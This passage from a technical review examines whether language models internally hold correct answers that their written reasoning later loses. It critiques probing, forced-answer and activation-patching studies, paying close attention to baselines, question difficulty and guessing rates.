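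With more flexible probes, it is harder to rule out that the probe itself has learned to work out which answers are correct. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), small non-linear probes beat linear ones by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on the kind of data they were trained on. The probes' extra capacity could explain that gain, but they also did better in five of six tests on new data, which suggests that linear probes miss some of the information in the model. Even so, the AUROC on new datasets was only 0.57 to 0.74. Orgad and colleagues likewise found that a probe trained on one task rarely beat output probabilities on a different one. So a probe that detects correct answers about films is not evidence that the model represents truth in general, and researchers can't assume that the probe works on arithmetic.

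Question difficulty is a more serious problem, at least for success probes. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that often errs on history. A probe can learn to predict failure whenever a question is about history, and will then predict failure even on a question about Lincoln that the model can answer.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested how much of the signal is specific to the model and how much comes from the question. They predicted one model's success from the hidden states of another model that had read the same question. Across whole test sets, this worked about as well as using the model's own hidden states, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the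 other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now predicted its success better, closing about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. This advantage appeared a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and grew from there. On mathematics they found no advantage at any depth, so success probes on mathematical problems may detect little more than which problems are hard.

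Comparing answers to the same question, as K does by design, avoids this because the difficulty is constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a model that runs its text through the same layers repeatedly. Simple features of the question predicted success across questions about as well as the hidden states did, but the hidden states still carried a signal when two answers to the same question were compared. Bulut found no such signal after four tokens, but this study used hidden states from between 16 and 128 tokens, so the signal may need some text to build up.

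Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. If they had used whatever the model answered, the correct answers would have come mostly from questions it knew and the wrong ones from questions it didn't, so the probe might have learned to recognise familiar questions. Their method has another risk. The correct answers in the training set were also the ones to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the probe may have learned probability instead of correctness. But such a probe would rank an answer with a probability below 1% near the bottom, so this could not explain the cases in which such an answer came first.

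*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning about format. The study used 750 questions from three benchmarks that test deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, one linear probe identified the type of reasoning and another identified the benchmark, both with 100% accuracy. The researchers then subtracted from the hidden states everything that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

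Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing all information about the benchmark necessarily removed information about the reasoning type too. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may have deleted a genuine signal. They showed that the original 100% score was not evidence of separate reasoning modes, because a probe that detected only the benchmark would have scored the same.

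Probes for correctness have the same weakness when right and wrong answers look different. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions, ten visible features such as length and completeness predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 in the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot in the text. In a yes-or-no task, the researchers made wrong conclusions resemble right ones, for instance by swapping who did what to whom. On these swaps the probe had an AUROC of 0.915, which dropped to 0.592 when they deleted the premises, so the probe was using the relation between premises and conclusion. On simple negations it reached 0.933 without any premises, presumably because many negated sentences sound implausible.

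### A graded standard

The word "knowledge" is too broad to be useful in judging these experiments. It is better to ask which level a latent answer reaches on a three-level scale: decodable, decodable beyond the text, or causally usable.

An answer is decodable if a probe recovers it on new questions more accurately than the same probe recovers arbitrary labels. Decodability can't be enough for knowledge, because the reasoning modes that Sahoo and colleagues describe would also meet this standard.

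To be decodable beyond the text, an answer must be easier to recover from the hidden states than from anything an outsider could see, including the question's wording, length and difficulty. Qwen3-0.6B's verdicts meet this condition. The probe predicted validity with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap between premises and conclusion and 0.642 for a separate model that read the text. Researchers should also compare the probe with the model's output probabilities, but that comparison tests whether the knowledge is hidden, since a model can still know an answer that its output probabilities reveal.

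A latent answer is causally usable if the model can act on it. The direct way to test this is to change the hidden states and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. When Sahoo and colleagues did this, pushing hidden states towards another reasoning mode corrected 40.0% of a small set of wrong answers. Random pushes corrected 31.7% on average, and about 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one. The experiments of Halawi and colleagues give better evidence of usability, because accuracy recovered when they removed the copying heads without adding anything. The study by Villuri and colleagues also gives better evidence, because four worked examples raised Qwen3-0.6B from 50% to 81%. The examples came from other logical structures, and they mainly moved the cutoff while largely preserving the order of the scores.

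Answers that models never gave in 1,000 attempts have not reached this level, but they may under other conditions, such as when the model reasons in writing first. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning brings out facts that are otherwise practically unreachable, even when the question needs no intermediate steps. But when the model wrote false facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

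A claim of overwriting requires the highest level of knowledge, because if the model could not have answered Thursday without the additional reasoning, the reasoning did not overwrite an answer it could have given. A correct forced answer that holds up over repeated samples meets this requirement directly, since the model has given the answer. A probe reading alone does not show whether the model could have given it.

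## How often models reach a correct answer and then lose it

Researchers count lost answers by forcing a model to answer at several points in the same trace. Ballon and colleagues let a model finish its reasoning, then force an answer at 10% intervals along the trace. They take the most probable option letter as the answer and its probability as a measure of confidence.

Ballon and colleagues did this with five open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions from many fields with up to ten options each. Full traces raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 percentage points over the direct answer. Random tokens of the same length raised or lowered it by at most about four points, and a trace written for a different question mostly lowered it, so the models benefited from the content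 of the reasoning. Even so, the models went from a correct direct answer to a wrong final one on 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions.

### Gains and losses behind an accuracy figure

Like the difference between accuracy with and without reasoning, the change in accuracy between any two points in a trace is a net figure. An answer gain is a change from wrong to right, so over N questions:

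change in accuracy = (answer gains − answer losses) / N

The identity also holds when gains and losses are added up over many successive points. A question that goes from wrong to right, back to wrong and then to right again contributes two gains and one loss, a net gain of one correct answer.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) report both terms in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*. They took traces from seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks and gave separate reader models roughly the last thousand tokens before a cut. Each reader chose an option, and they compared that choice with the one it made from the question alone. One reader, Jev, scores a fixed list of options without writing any text. The table gives Jev's results for 15,030 combinations of reasoning model and question.

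| Change from the question-only answer | After a tenth of the trace | After half | After the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 6.2% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Right to wrong | 3.7% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Accuracy (points) | +2.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |

Losses of correct answers grew as accuracy rose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which started from a lower accuracy, lost almost the same share of answers at the end of the trace (4.9%) but gained 19.8 points overall. So the size of a model's improvement is a poor indicator of how many correct answers it lost.

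These losses occurred in Jev, the model reading the trace, not in the reasoning model that wrote it. On completed traces, Jev chose the same option as the reasoning model 99.1% of the time, so most of its losses must be questions that Jev could answer alone but the reasoning model got wrong. This doesn't show whether the reasoning model ever had the right answer.

Gains minus losses must equal the net change in correct answers, so published counts can be checked against reported accuracy. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tracked a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 competition problems, with reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 118 gains and 38 losses. A net gain of 80 answers on 60 problems would raise accuracy by 133 percentage points, which is impossible. Their accuracy table shows a rise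 from 37.8% to 54.9%, or about ten problems.

The counts are also inconsistent with their definition. Each is supposed to cover all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting budget rises. Instead, the losses grow from 31 when counted from 1,000 tokens to 83 when counted from 16,000, where there are no further changes to count. The accuracies are odd too, since the model's deterministic output should give a whole number of correct answers, but 37.8% of 60 problems is 22.7. Zhou and colleagues conclude that losses overtake gains at about 7,000 tokens, but this conclusion deserves no weight because it depends entirely on the faulty counts.

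### Fragile correctness in Gemma 4 12B

A 2026 experiment on Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, tested directly whether a model can enter a state of "fragile correctness", in which it favours the correct answer but further reasoning can lead it to a wrong one. The experimenter applied Ballon and colleagues' protocol to all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and to 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, split evenly across that benchmark's subject categories.

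The model lost a correct answer on 179 of the 1,198 questions, or 14.9%. The rate was 12.2% on MMLU-Pro and 28.8% on GPQA Diamond. When the experimenter ran the 179 questions again, the model lost the answer again in 46.8% of cases, much more often than on comparison questions where its final answer had been correct or it had been wrong throughout. In about a quarter of the 179 cases, the model lost an answer in the rerun to which it had assigned a probability above 0.9.

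If a probe could detect the fragile state, software could stop the model before it lost the correct answer. The experimenter therefore trained linear probes on every fourth layer of the model, using ten runs of each of 150 questions. The model had previously lost correct answers on a third of these questions. Cutting each run at nine points gave 13,500 hidden states. Separate probes predicted whether the answer would change, whether it would change to a wrong one, whether a currently correct answer would be lost, and whether the current answer was correct.

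The probe for any change made the most accurate predictions but was the least useful for deciding when to stop, since a change can also be an improvement. The probe for losses was the most useful, but stopping when it predicted a loss raised accuracy by at most 5.2% on the questions with answer losses, a small gain given that a perfect signal would have saved every lost answer there. This figure also leaves out the gains that the same rule would have prevented on other questions.

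The probes had little to learn from because only 1,085 of the 13,500 examples (8%) were correct answers that the model went on to lose, and the model's confidence was low in most of these. Question difficulty may also have affected the results, since with ten runs per question, a probe could learn which questions tend to produce lost answers. Comparing runs of the same question, as Bulut did, would show whether the probes detected anything beyond this.

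### How many losses guessing would produce

As the Tuesday question illustrated, a model that guesses afresh at every point can show many answer losses without having known anything. With four options, nine checkpoints and a final answer, as in the Gemma experiment on GPQA Diamond, the share of questions with a loss would be:

0.75 × (1 − 0.75⁹) ≈ 0.69

With ten options, as on most of MMLU-Pro, the figure is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9⁹), or 55%.

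Gemma's loss rates are much lower, as expected if it knows many of the answers, but guessing on some of the questions would be enough to produce them. The model would show the observed losses if it guessed on about two-fifths of the GPQA Diamond questions and a little over a fifth of the MMLU-Pro questions, and never changed its answers to the rest. These shares are only a rough guide, because real guesses tend to persist from one checkpoint to the next, so the model would have to guess on more questions to produce the same losses.

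Ballon and colleagues found that losses were about twice as common on GPQA Diamond as on MMLU-Pro, and they suggest that extended reasoning occasionally leads models to wrong answers on harder questions. They compared only the direct and final answers, so the same arithmetic offers another explanation. For a model that guesses both times, the chance of a loss is 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%, with GPQA Diamond's four options and 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, with MMLU-Pro's ten. The number of options alone would therefore produce a difference of about that size.

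The reruns of Gemma don't rule out guessing either. If the model were guessing on a question, we would expect another loss in 69% of reruns with four options and 55% with ten. The observed rate of 46.8% is below both. Repeated losses show that the problem is concentrated in certain questions, but guessing on hard questions would produce the same pattern.

High confidence is better evidence that a model had the answer, because a model that lacked the answer should not assign 90% to one option. A low-confidence lead is very weak evidence. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an image-reading model, ultimately got wrong. Before any reasoning, the correct option was slightly ahead, with a probability of 0.285, but after a quarter of the trace the wrong option led. A simple count would include this as a lost correct answer despite the small initial lead.

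But even a confident forced answer may not be settled. Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose during the reasoning for both correct and incorrect answers. A forced answer may also repeat the latest claim in the text. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested this at 90 points where a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, had given the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers inserted a sentence announcing an error and proposing a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model gave that wrong answer 64.4% of the time and the correct one 32.2%. Presumably, a correct claim made in passing can change the forced answer just as easily.

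### What would rule guessing out

The reruns in the Gemma experiment started from the question rather than from the checkpoint with the correct answer. One commenter thought this made them more informative about the question's difficulty than about the state at the checkpoint. The commenter proposed keeping the trace up to that checkpoint, removing the instruction to stop, and sampling several continuations. If most of them failed to reach the correct answer, that would show the state was fragile.

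The experimenter agreed that this would add some evidence but doubted that it would add much. On a hard question, the model might reach the correct answer by luck at one checkpoint. Most continuations would still end wrong, because the model had never known the answer.

The objection is sound, but comparing the continuations with repeated forced answers, as in the Tuesday example, would answer it. The commenter's proposal measures only C, the probability that a continuation from the checkpoint ends correctly. The comparison also needs F, the probability that a forced answer at the same checkpoint is correct, measured over repeated draws with the options in different orders. Continuing lowers accuracy by F − C. For a pure guess among four options, F and C are both about 0.25, so the drop is about zero, and guessing therefore can't explain a large drop.

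Estimating both probabilities takes more than a handful of draws. Bulut calculates that when a state has an even chance of success, at least three of four draws will succeed 31% of the time, and at least six of eight will succeed 14% of the time.

Caldarella and colleagues give a different argument against guessing. If lost answers were mostly random fluctuations, they should be at least as common in multiple-choice questions, where a random answer is often right. But their image-reading models lost the correct answer on 24% of the free-form questions they had solved at some point, compared with 11% of the multiple-choice ones. Blind guessing is unlikely to explain the free-form losses, because a model rarely produces the correct number by chance. The models could still have been switching between a few answers they had worked out. A model that chose at random each time between two results,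 one of them correct, would show a loss on about half the questions in either format. The two formats also contain different questions, which may differ in difficulty.

### Brief reversals and the number of checkpoints

The more often researchers force an answer, the more short-lived correct answers they find. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* shows how common brief changes are. The researchers forced an answer after every sentence and counted a change as transient if the model returned to its earlier answer within a few sentences. To filter out these changes, they then accepted a new answer only after it had lasted several consecutive sentences.

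On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B changed its answer 3.59 times per trace before smoothing and 0.61 times after. On mathematics problems, smoothing reduced the count for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort from 13.83 to 2.72. About four-fifths of the apparent changes therefore did not last. Qwen3-4B kept its direct answer throughout on 58.6% of the multiple-choice questions and 97.7% of software-tool selection tasks. These figures include all answer changes, not just losses of a correct answer, but a loss count with a checkpoint after every sentence would include many of the same short-lived changes.

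Some reversals do not appear in the written reasoning. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* audited traces in which forced answers switched between correct and incorrect. In about 40% of the reversals, the forced answer changed while the candidate answer in the text stayed the same.

Published loss rates therefore depend heavily on the counting rule. The last column of the table shows the score that a model would get under the same rule if it made a new guess each time.

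| Source | Model and questions | When a correct answer counts | Loss rate | Rate from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballon and colleagues | Five open models, GPQA Diamond | Before reasoning | 7–11% | 19% |
| Ballon and colleagues | Five open models, MMLU-Pro | Before reasoning | 4–5% | 9% |
| Fragile correctness experiment | Gemma 4 12B, GPQA Diamond | At any of nine points | 28.8% | 69% |
| Fragile correctness experiment | Gemma 4 12B, MMLU-Pro | At any of nine points | 12.2% | 55% |
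| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3 and InternS1, GPQA | Before reasoning or after any line | 20.3–22.1% | 75% |

Both the models and the counting rules differ, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from the rules. Caldarella and colleagues also report a loss rate of 33.3% for each of their two language models on a mathematics competition. Their percentages fit samples as small as 12 and 18 problems, which would mean four losses for one model and six for the other.

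They also found that about 100 steps after a model first reached the correct answer, the probability that it was still correct had fallen to about 0.2. Few traces last that long, so the drop may not reflect a steady decay of correct answers. The image-reading models wrote about 17 steps on average, so traces that run for another 100 steps probably come mostly from questions the model was struggling with anyway.

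### What continuing costs

The commenter's proposal resembles an existing method. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* measures C along whole traces by sampling 16 continuations after every 16 tokens. The study covers 16 open models, all small or fairly old by current standards, on four mathematics and science benchmarks. It calls a failed trace an "escape" if the correct answer was the most common outcome at the start but not at the end, and a "failed rescue" if the correct answer became the most common outcome only partway through and then lost that position. In the other failed traces, the correct answer was never the most common outcome, or it was the most common at the end but the trace came out wrong by chance. Models with similar accuracy had quite different proportions of these failures.

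An escape describes an answer loss well, but it does not show that the reasoning did harm. C already averages over everything the model might write next, so on average it stays the same as the model writes. If 12 of 16 continuations from the start are correct, C is about 0.75, and roughly a quarter of all traces will end wrong however the model gets there. Most of those will be escapes, each with a point where the text took a wrong turn, even though the model's overall chance of success was about 75% from the start. We again need F to tell whether the model should have stopped. Sampling error also adds to the count. With 16 continuations, two almost equally likely answers can swap places by chance, and one brief lead is enough to turn a trace into a failed rescue.

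In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) continued a model's reasoning from many intermediate points and took the most frequent answer. This method was often more accurate than using the original final answer. The improvement could occur because models reach correct answers and then lose them, but ordinary majority voting would also produce it by evening out unlucky draws, even when later reasoning does no damage.

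*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* comes closest to measuring F − C. The researchers took every trace in which R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B gave a correct forced answer to a mathematics problem within the first 2,048 tokens, and used the first checkpoint where it did so, which gave them 379 starting points. They chose these without looking at how the traces ended, whereas the Gemma reruns started from questions already known to have gone wrong. Since the forced answer was correct at all 379 points, any drop in accuracy by the end resulted from continuing the trace.

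That loss was between 1% and 4%, or about 4 to 15 traces, depending on how the researchers defined the final answer and on the sampling temperature. Lucky guesses among the 379 would raise the measured loss, because the model would tend to abandon them later, so the loss may be smaller for answers that weren't guesses. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* reports a similar figure for a larger model, gpt-oss-20b. Its excess reversals after a correct forced answer reached 3.56% on TruthfulQA, where the effect was especially large.

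Effects this small are close to the limits of the method. In some of the truncated traces in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, the model also gave an answer without the phrase that forces one. The forced and unforced answers were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of these cases. They differed in the other 14.3%, a rate several times as large as the measured effect. Such disagreements can cancel out in an average over 379 traces, but they make it risky to call any single trace a case of overwriting based on one forced answer.

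## What hidden states contain when the written reasoning goes wrong

A forced answer shows only what a model would answer at one point in a trace. The hidden states of a failed trace might also contain a sign that something has gone wrong, enough information to solve the problem, or a correct answer the model could have given. Reasoning can only overwrite an answer the model already had, so it matters which of these a study finds. Four studies from 2026 looked for them, and their results seem to conflict at first.

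### Signs that a trace has gone wrong

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write solutions to 100 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. For each model, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the solution to predict whether the answer was wrong. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for checking whether five sampled solutions agreed and 0.67 for asking the model for its confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model rated its confidence at 4.55 on average for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in their wrong solutions.

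The 0.95 is the best of five results on new problems, and the other four lie between 0.72 and 0.85. More seriously, the probe may detect hard problems instead of errors. To check, the researchers sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the right and wrong solutions to problems that a model solved only some of the time. In four models, the probe's error scores were higher for the wrong solutions, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these differences correspond to an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.69. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the study, the scores were slightly higher for the right solutions. Most of the 0.95 therefore probably comes from differences between problems.

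Some of the probes' accuracy may also come from detecting unfinished solutions. The researchers list a 512-token limit on the written reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B got only 33% of the problems right, compared with 53% for the 3B model, probably because the limit cut off many of the larger model's solutions, which then counted as wrong. A probe on the last token could easily recognise a solution that stops in the middle.

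The claim that the written text hides the errors rests on a separate comparison. A probe on the hidden state from the first step of a solution had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that used only the words of that step had 0.59. The comparison favours the probe, because the hidden state also contains information from the question, which the text classifier never saw. The 0.95 result has no comparable text baseline. Counting words is also a poor way to find mistakes. In one of the researchers' examples, a farmer collects 260 litres of milk a day, and the model multiplies by 30 to get the weekly total. The model rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, and the probe gave a 93% chance of an error, but anyone who reads the step can see the mistake.

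In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used more data and a stronger text baseline. They sampled 144,000 traces each from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. Their main probe, a small transformer that reads hidden states from every step, predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the trace backtracks and where the final answer appears, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance to credit the probe with using information in the hidden states only if it beat the text classifier by at least 0.05, which it did not. But adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe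 picked up something that these features missed.

The two studies' gaps, 0.20 and 0.04, differ partly because Yuan and colleagues measured theirs after a single step, when the text contains little evidence, while Subhnil and colleagues measured theirs at the end of the trace. Thinking-mode traces also contain more visible signs of trouble, because reasoning models often write that something looks wrong and start again, while the solutions that Yuan and colleagues studied almost never hedged.

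The probe's apparent advantage also depends on the quality of the text classifier it is compared with. When Subhnil and colleagues gave their eleven features to a simpler classifier, AUROC fell to 0.75 and 0.74, which would have nearly doubled that advantage. They also used only hard problems, which left the probe fewer differences in difficulty to exploit.

Because of a padding error in their setup, the state used for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the traces. Orgad and colleagues had found that correctness is easiest to read at the answer itself, so the error may have lowered the probe's accuracy and made the hidden states look less informative than they are. Even so, 0.04 is the better estimate of what hidden states add once a reasoning model has finished its trace.

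The probe also missed most failures. On problems that Qwen3-8B never solved in any sampled continuation, the probe gave 80% of the wrong traces at least a 50% chance of being correct. About five in six traces in the dataset were correct, so a well-calibrated probe will lean towards "correct". But if the hidden states had clearly encoded the errors, the probe should have been able to detect them despite that tendency.

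### Trying to repair the error

If a model does register an error, changing that internal signal might correct the answer. Yuan and colleagues tried subtracting the probe's error direction from the hidden states while the model was writing:

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and h · ŵ measures how far the hidden state h extends in that direction. Setting α to 1 removes this component, and larger values reverse it. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the 3B model's accuracy fell by 6 points at α = 8.

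They also sampled 12 solutions per problem and kept the one the probe gave the lowest error score. At least one of the 3B model's 12 solutions was correct on 88% of the problems. The probe's choice was correct on 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. This result is expected if the probe mainly recognises hard problems, since that doesn't help in choosing between solutions to the same problem. Asking the model to revise its work was no better, raising accuracy by just one point even when it revised only the wrong solutions.

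Yuan and colleagues consider activation patching the strongest test. For problems that a model solved only some of the time, they copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new run. Replacing the states lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the two sets of states equally lowered it to 0% because the output became incoherent. They conclude that the error signal is diagnostic, not causal.

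That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A patch that wrecks the output can't show whether the model uses the error signal, because it disrupts everything else as well. In the 7B model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy on these problems from 33% to 47%. But those percentages fit a sample as small as 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two problems.

The probe's weights may also be the wrong thing to subtract. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights of their own probes with the direction in which the two classes of hidden states differed. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. Subtracting a probe's weights can therefore leave most of the difference in place. Four simple repairs did little or no good in the experiments, but the model might still use the signal.

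### How many wrong traces the model could have saved

Repair is possible only if the model can still reach the correct answer. To test this, Subhnil and colleagues sampled continuations from checkpoints along each wrong trace, usually eight at every second step. The share that ended correctly estimates C, the chance of success if the model continues from that checkpoint. They then sorted the wrong traces into three types.

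| Type | Where more than 10% of continuations succeed | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | At no checkpoint | 56% | 53% |
| Derailed (the paper's term is PIT) | At one or more checkpoints, but not the last | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | At the last checkpoint | 5% | 9% |

Suppose the model generates eight continuations from each of six successive checkpoints, and 4, 3, 0, 2, 0 and 0 of them succeed. The trace is derailed, and the step that made it unrecoverable lies between the fourth and fifth checkpoints. The zero at the third checkpoint doesn't mark that step, because the model could still succeed from the fourth.

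Fewer than half of the wrong traces were recoverable at any point, even though a single success in eight continuations was enough to pass the 10% mark. That threshold is lenient. If each continuation had only a 2% chance of success, 80 continuations from ten checkpoints would still include at least one success 80% of the time. The researchers reduced this problem by rechecking some checkpoints with 16 continuations, where one success isn't enough. But the test was also strict, because each continuation had to finish within 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to about 16,000. Some capability gaps may be problems on which the model ran out of tokens.

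Researchers who sorted failures by other criteria also found little worth saving in many failed traces. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), which studied a weaker model, only 32.9% of failed traces contained a false equation that could be located, and about half of those had it in the first step. At most 16% of failures therefore had correct work before the first false equation. This count excludes traces that began well but failed for another reason, such as misreading the question.

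In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,423 failed problems by what fixed them. Retrying was enough for 43%, and nothing they tried worked for 20%. On the other 37%, retrying succeeded at most half the time. Changing the model's token probabilities, usually by mixing in those of an earlier version of the model, worked better. The 37% is probably too high, because the comparison used the best of four such changes, which gave them four chances to beat retrying. Still, a model may be able to solve a problem that it fails in every ordinary attempt, which is a reason not to take "capability gap" literally.

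Most derailed traces never had a very high chance of success, although they seem the obvious place to look for overwriting. In the data Subhnil and colleagues used to test their probe, 7% of the wrong traces from the 4B model and 8% of those from the 8B model derailed after a checkpoint where more than three-quarters of continuations succeeded.

Even these may not be cases of overwriting, because C alone doesn't show whether the model already had the answer. The method can also miss real cases. If a model has the correct answer but nearly always abandons it when it continues, C is low and the method classifies the trace as a capability gap.

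The hidden states were little help in finding where a trace derailed. The failing step tends to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through, so the baseline for the probes was a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the trace's length. For the 4B model, this rule came within two steps of the failing step in 46.9% of derailed traces. A probe trained for the task did so in 46.3%, and none of its ten training runs beat the rule. For the 8B model, a different probe scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule. Averaging five of the 4B probes did beat the rule by 2.6 points in one configuration, so the states contain at least some information about the location. The labels are noisy because they depend on a handful of continuations, which limits how well any probe could score.

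The probes also disagreed about which failures were worse. For the 8B model, the probe trained on final answers rated a derailed trace as more likely correct than a near miss 76% of the time. A probe trained on whether continuations succeeded did so 40% of the time, using the same hidden states. Claims about what a model represents internally can therefore depend on how the researchers trained the probe.

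### A correct answer from one hidden state

In the patching experiment described earlier, for over 99% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, Mehrafarin and colleagues found at least one patch that produced the correct answer. With ordinary reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of the problems and Qwen2.5-7B solved 89.2%. Each patch replaced only the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt, and the model could then write up to 400 tokens. They tried patches from every token of the trace at about half of the layers.

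"At least one patch works" is a generous measure. A trace of 200 tokens patched at 16 layers gives 3,200 attempts. If each had a chance of only 0.1% and they were independent, the probability of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

In practice, neighbouring states are similar, so their outcomes are not independent and the probability would be lower. Successes were also usually much more common than in this example. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, 12.6% of patches succeeded on average, with a median of 8.1%, or about 260 patches out of 3,200. When one correct and one failed trace are drawn at random, the correct trace has the larger share of successful patches 82% of the time.

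Of the successful patches, 20.7% still worked with random vectors. This control covered about 65,000 patches from 100 questions, so random vectors succeeded roughly 13,500 times, or 135 times per question on average. Unless a few questions account for nearly all of these successes, many questions would pass the "at least one" test with random vectors alone.

Many successful patches seem to have worked by making the model reason again. After a patch, Llama was correct 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution, but only 10.8% of the time when it wrote just a final answer, not much more than the 8.7% it achieved with the unpatched prompt. Still, for 92.7% of the questions, at least one answer-only run was correct.

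The position of the successful patches also suggests that the model made a fresh attempt. With enough room to write, the best single position in the first quarter of the trace recovered 71% to 80% of the questions, while no later position recovered more than 24%. That early in a trace, there is little finished work to transfer. In one failed trace, on a question about jellyfish, the model calculated 60 × 60 × 4 as 144,000, ten times too much. The patch that led to the correct answer came from the token "jelly" at layer 1, where a hidden state contains little beyond the token itself. In the patched run, the model wrote out the multiplication again and got it right. A model that solves 85% of these questions in one attempt would probably solve nearly all of them in several thousand ordinary attempts.

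The models also got most of these questions wrong when they answered directly, without reasoning. Direct accuracy was 8.7% for Llama and 19.8% for Qwen, so reasoning must have corrected a wrong answer on at least 76% of Llama's questions and 69% of Qwen's. It can have replaced a correct direct answer with a wrong one on at most 8.7% of Llama's questions and 10.8% of Qwen's.

In the puzzles that Han and colleagues used, the answer also became readable only at the end. Before Qwen3.5-4B had written anything, a probe predicted its final answer no better than guessing. The probe's accuracy was still 18% sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, then rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

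### Directions built from the correct answer

In a follow-up from November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the patching to 25 tasks and used the results to steer the model. For each question, they patched the states of the trace into the direct-answer prompt one at a time. They averaged the states that had led to the correct answer, averaged the rest, and subtracted half of the second average from the first. They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length, and let the model answer.

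| Accuracy averaged over 25 tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated towards the average of its failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated towards the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

The rotated models wrote about 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 and 245 when they reasoned. The rotation led to the correct answer on 64% of the questions that Llama had missed both with and without reasoning, and on 70% of those that Qwen had.

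The researchers used the correct answer to build each direction, so these results are weaker evidence than they appear that the models had the answers all along. On 22 of the 25 tasks, the answer is yes or no, true or false, or a letter. If the correct option is B, the successful states are those that made the model answer B, and their average may just be a direction that makes it answer B. On the yes-or-no and true-or-false tasks, 46% of Qwen's patches succeeded, about what coin flips would produce.

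The rotation could also make the model answer incorrectly. When Llama judged whether logical expressions were true or false, rotating towards the failed states lowered its accuracy from 58% to 7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of those runs may have given no readable answer, which counted as wrong. A useful control would build directions from the patches that led to one particular wrong option. If those directions produced that option just as reliably, the method would show only that the researchers can control the model's answer.

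So far, nobody can find these directions without using the correct answer. Using the average direction for a task worked no better than the direct prompt, and neither did training a model to predict the direction from the prompt.

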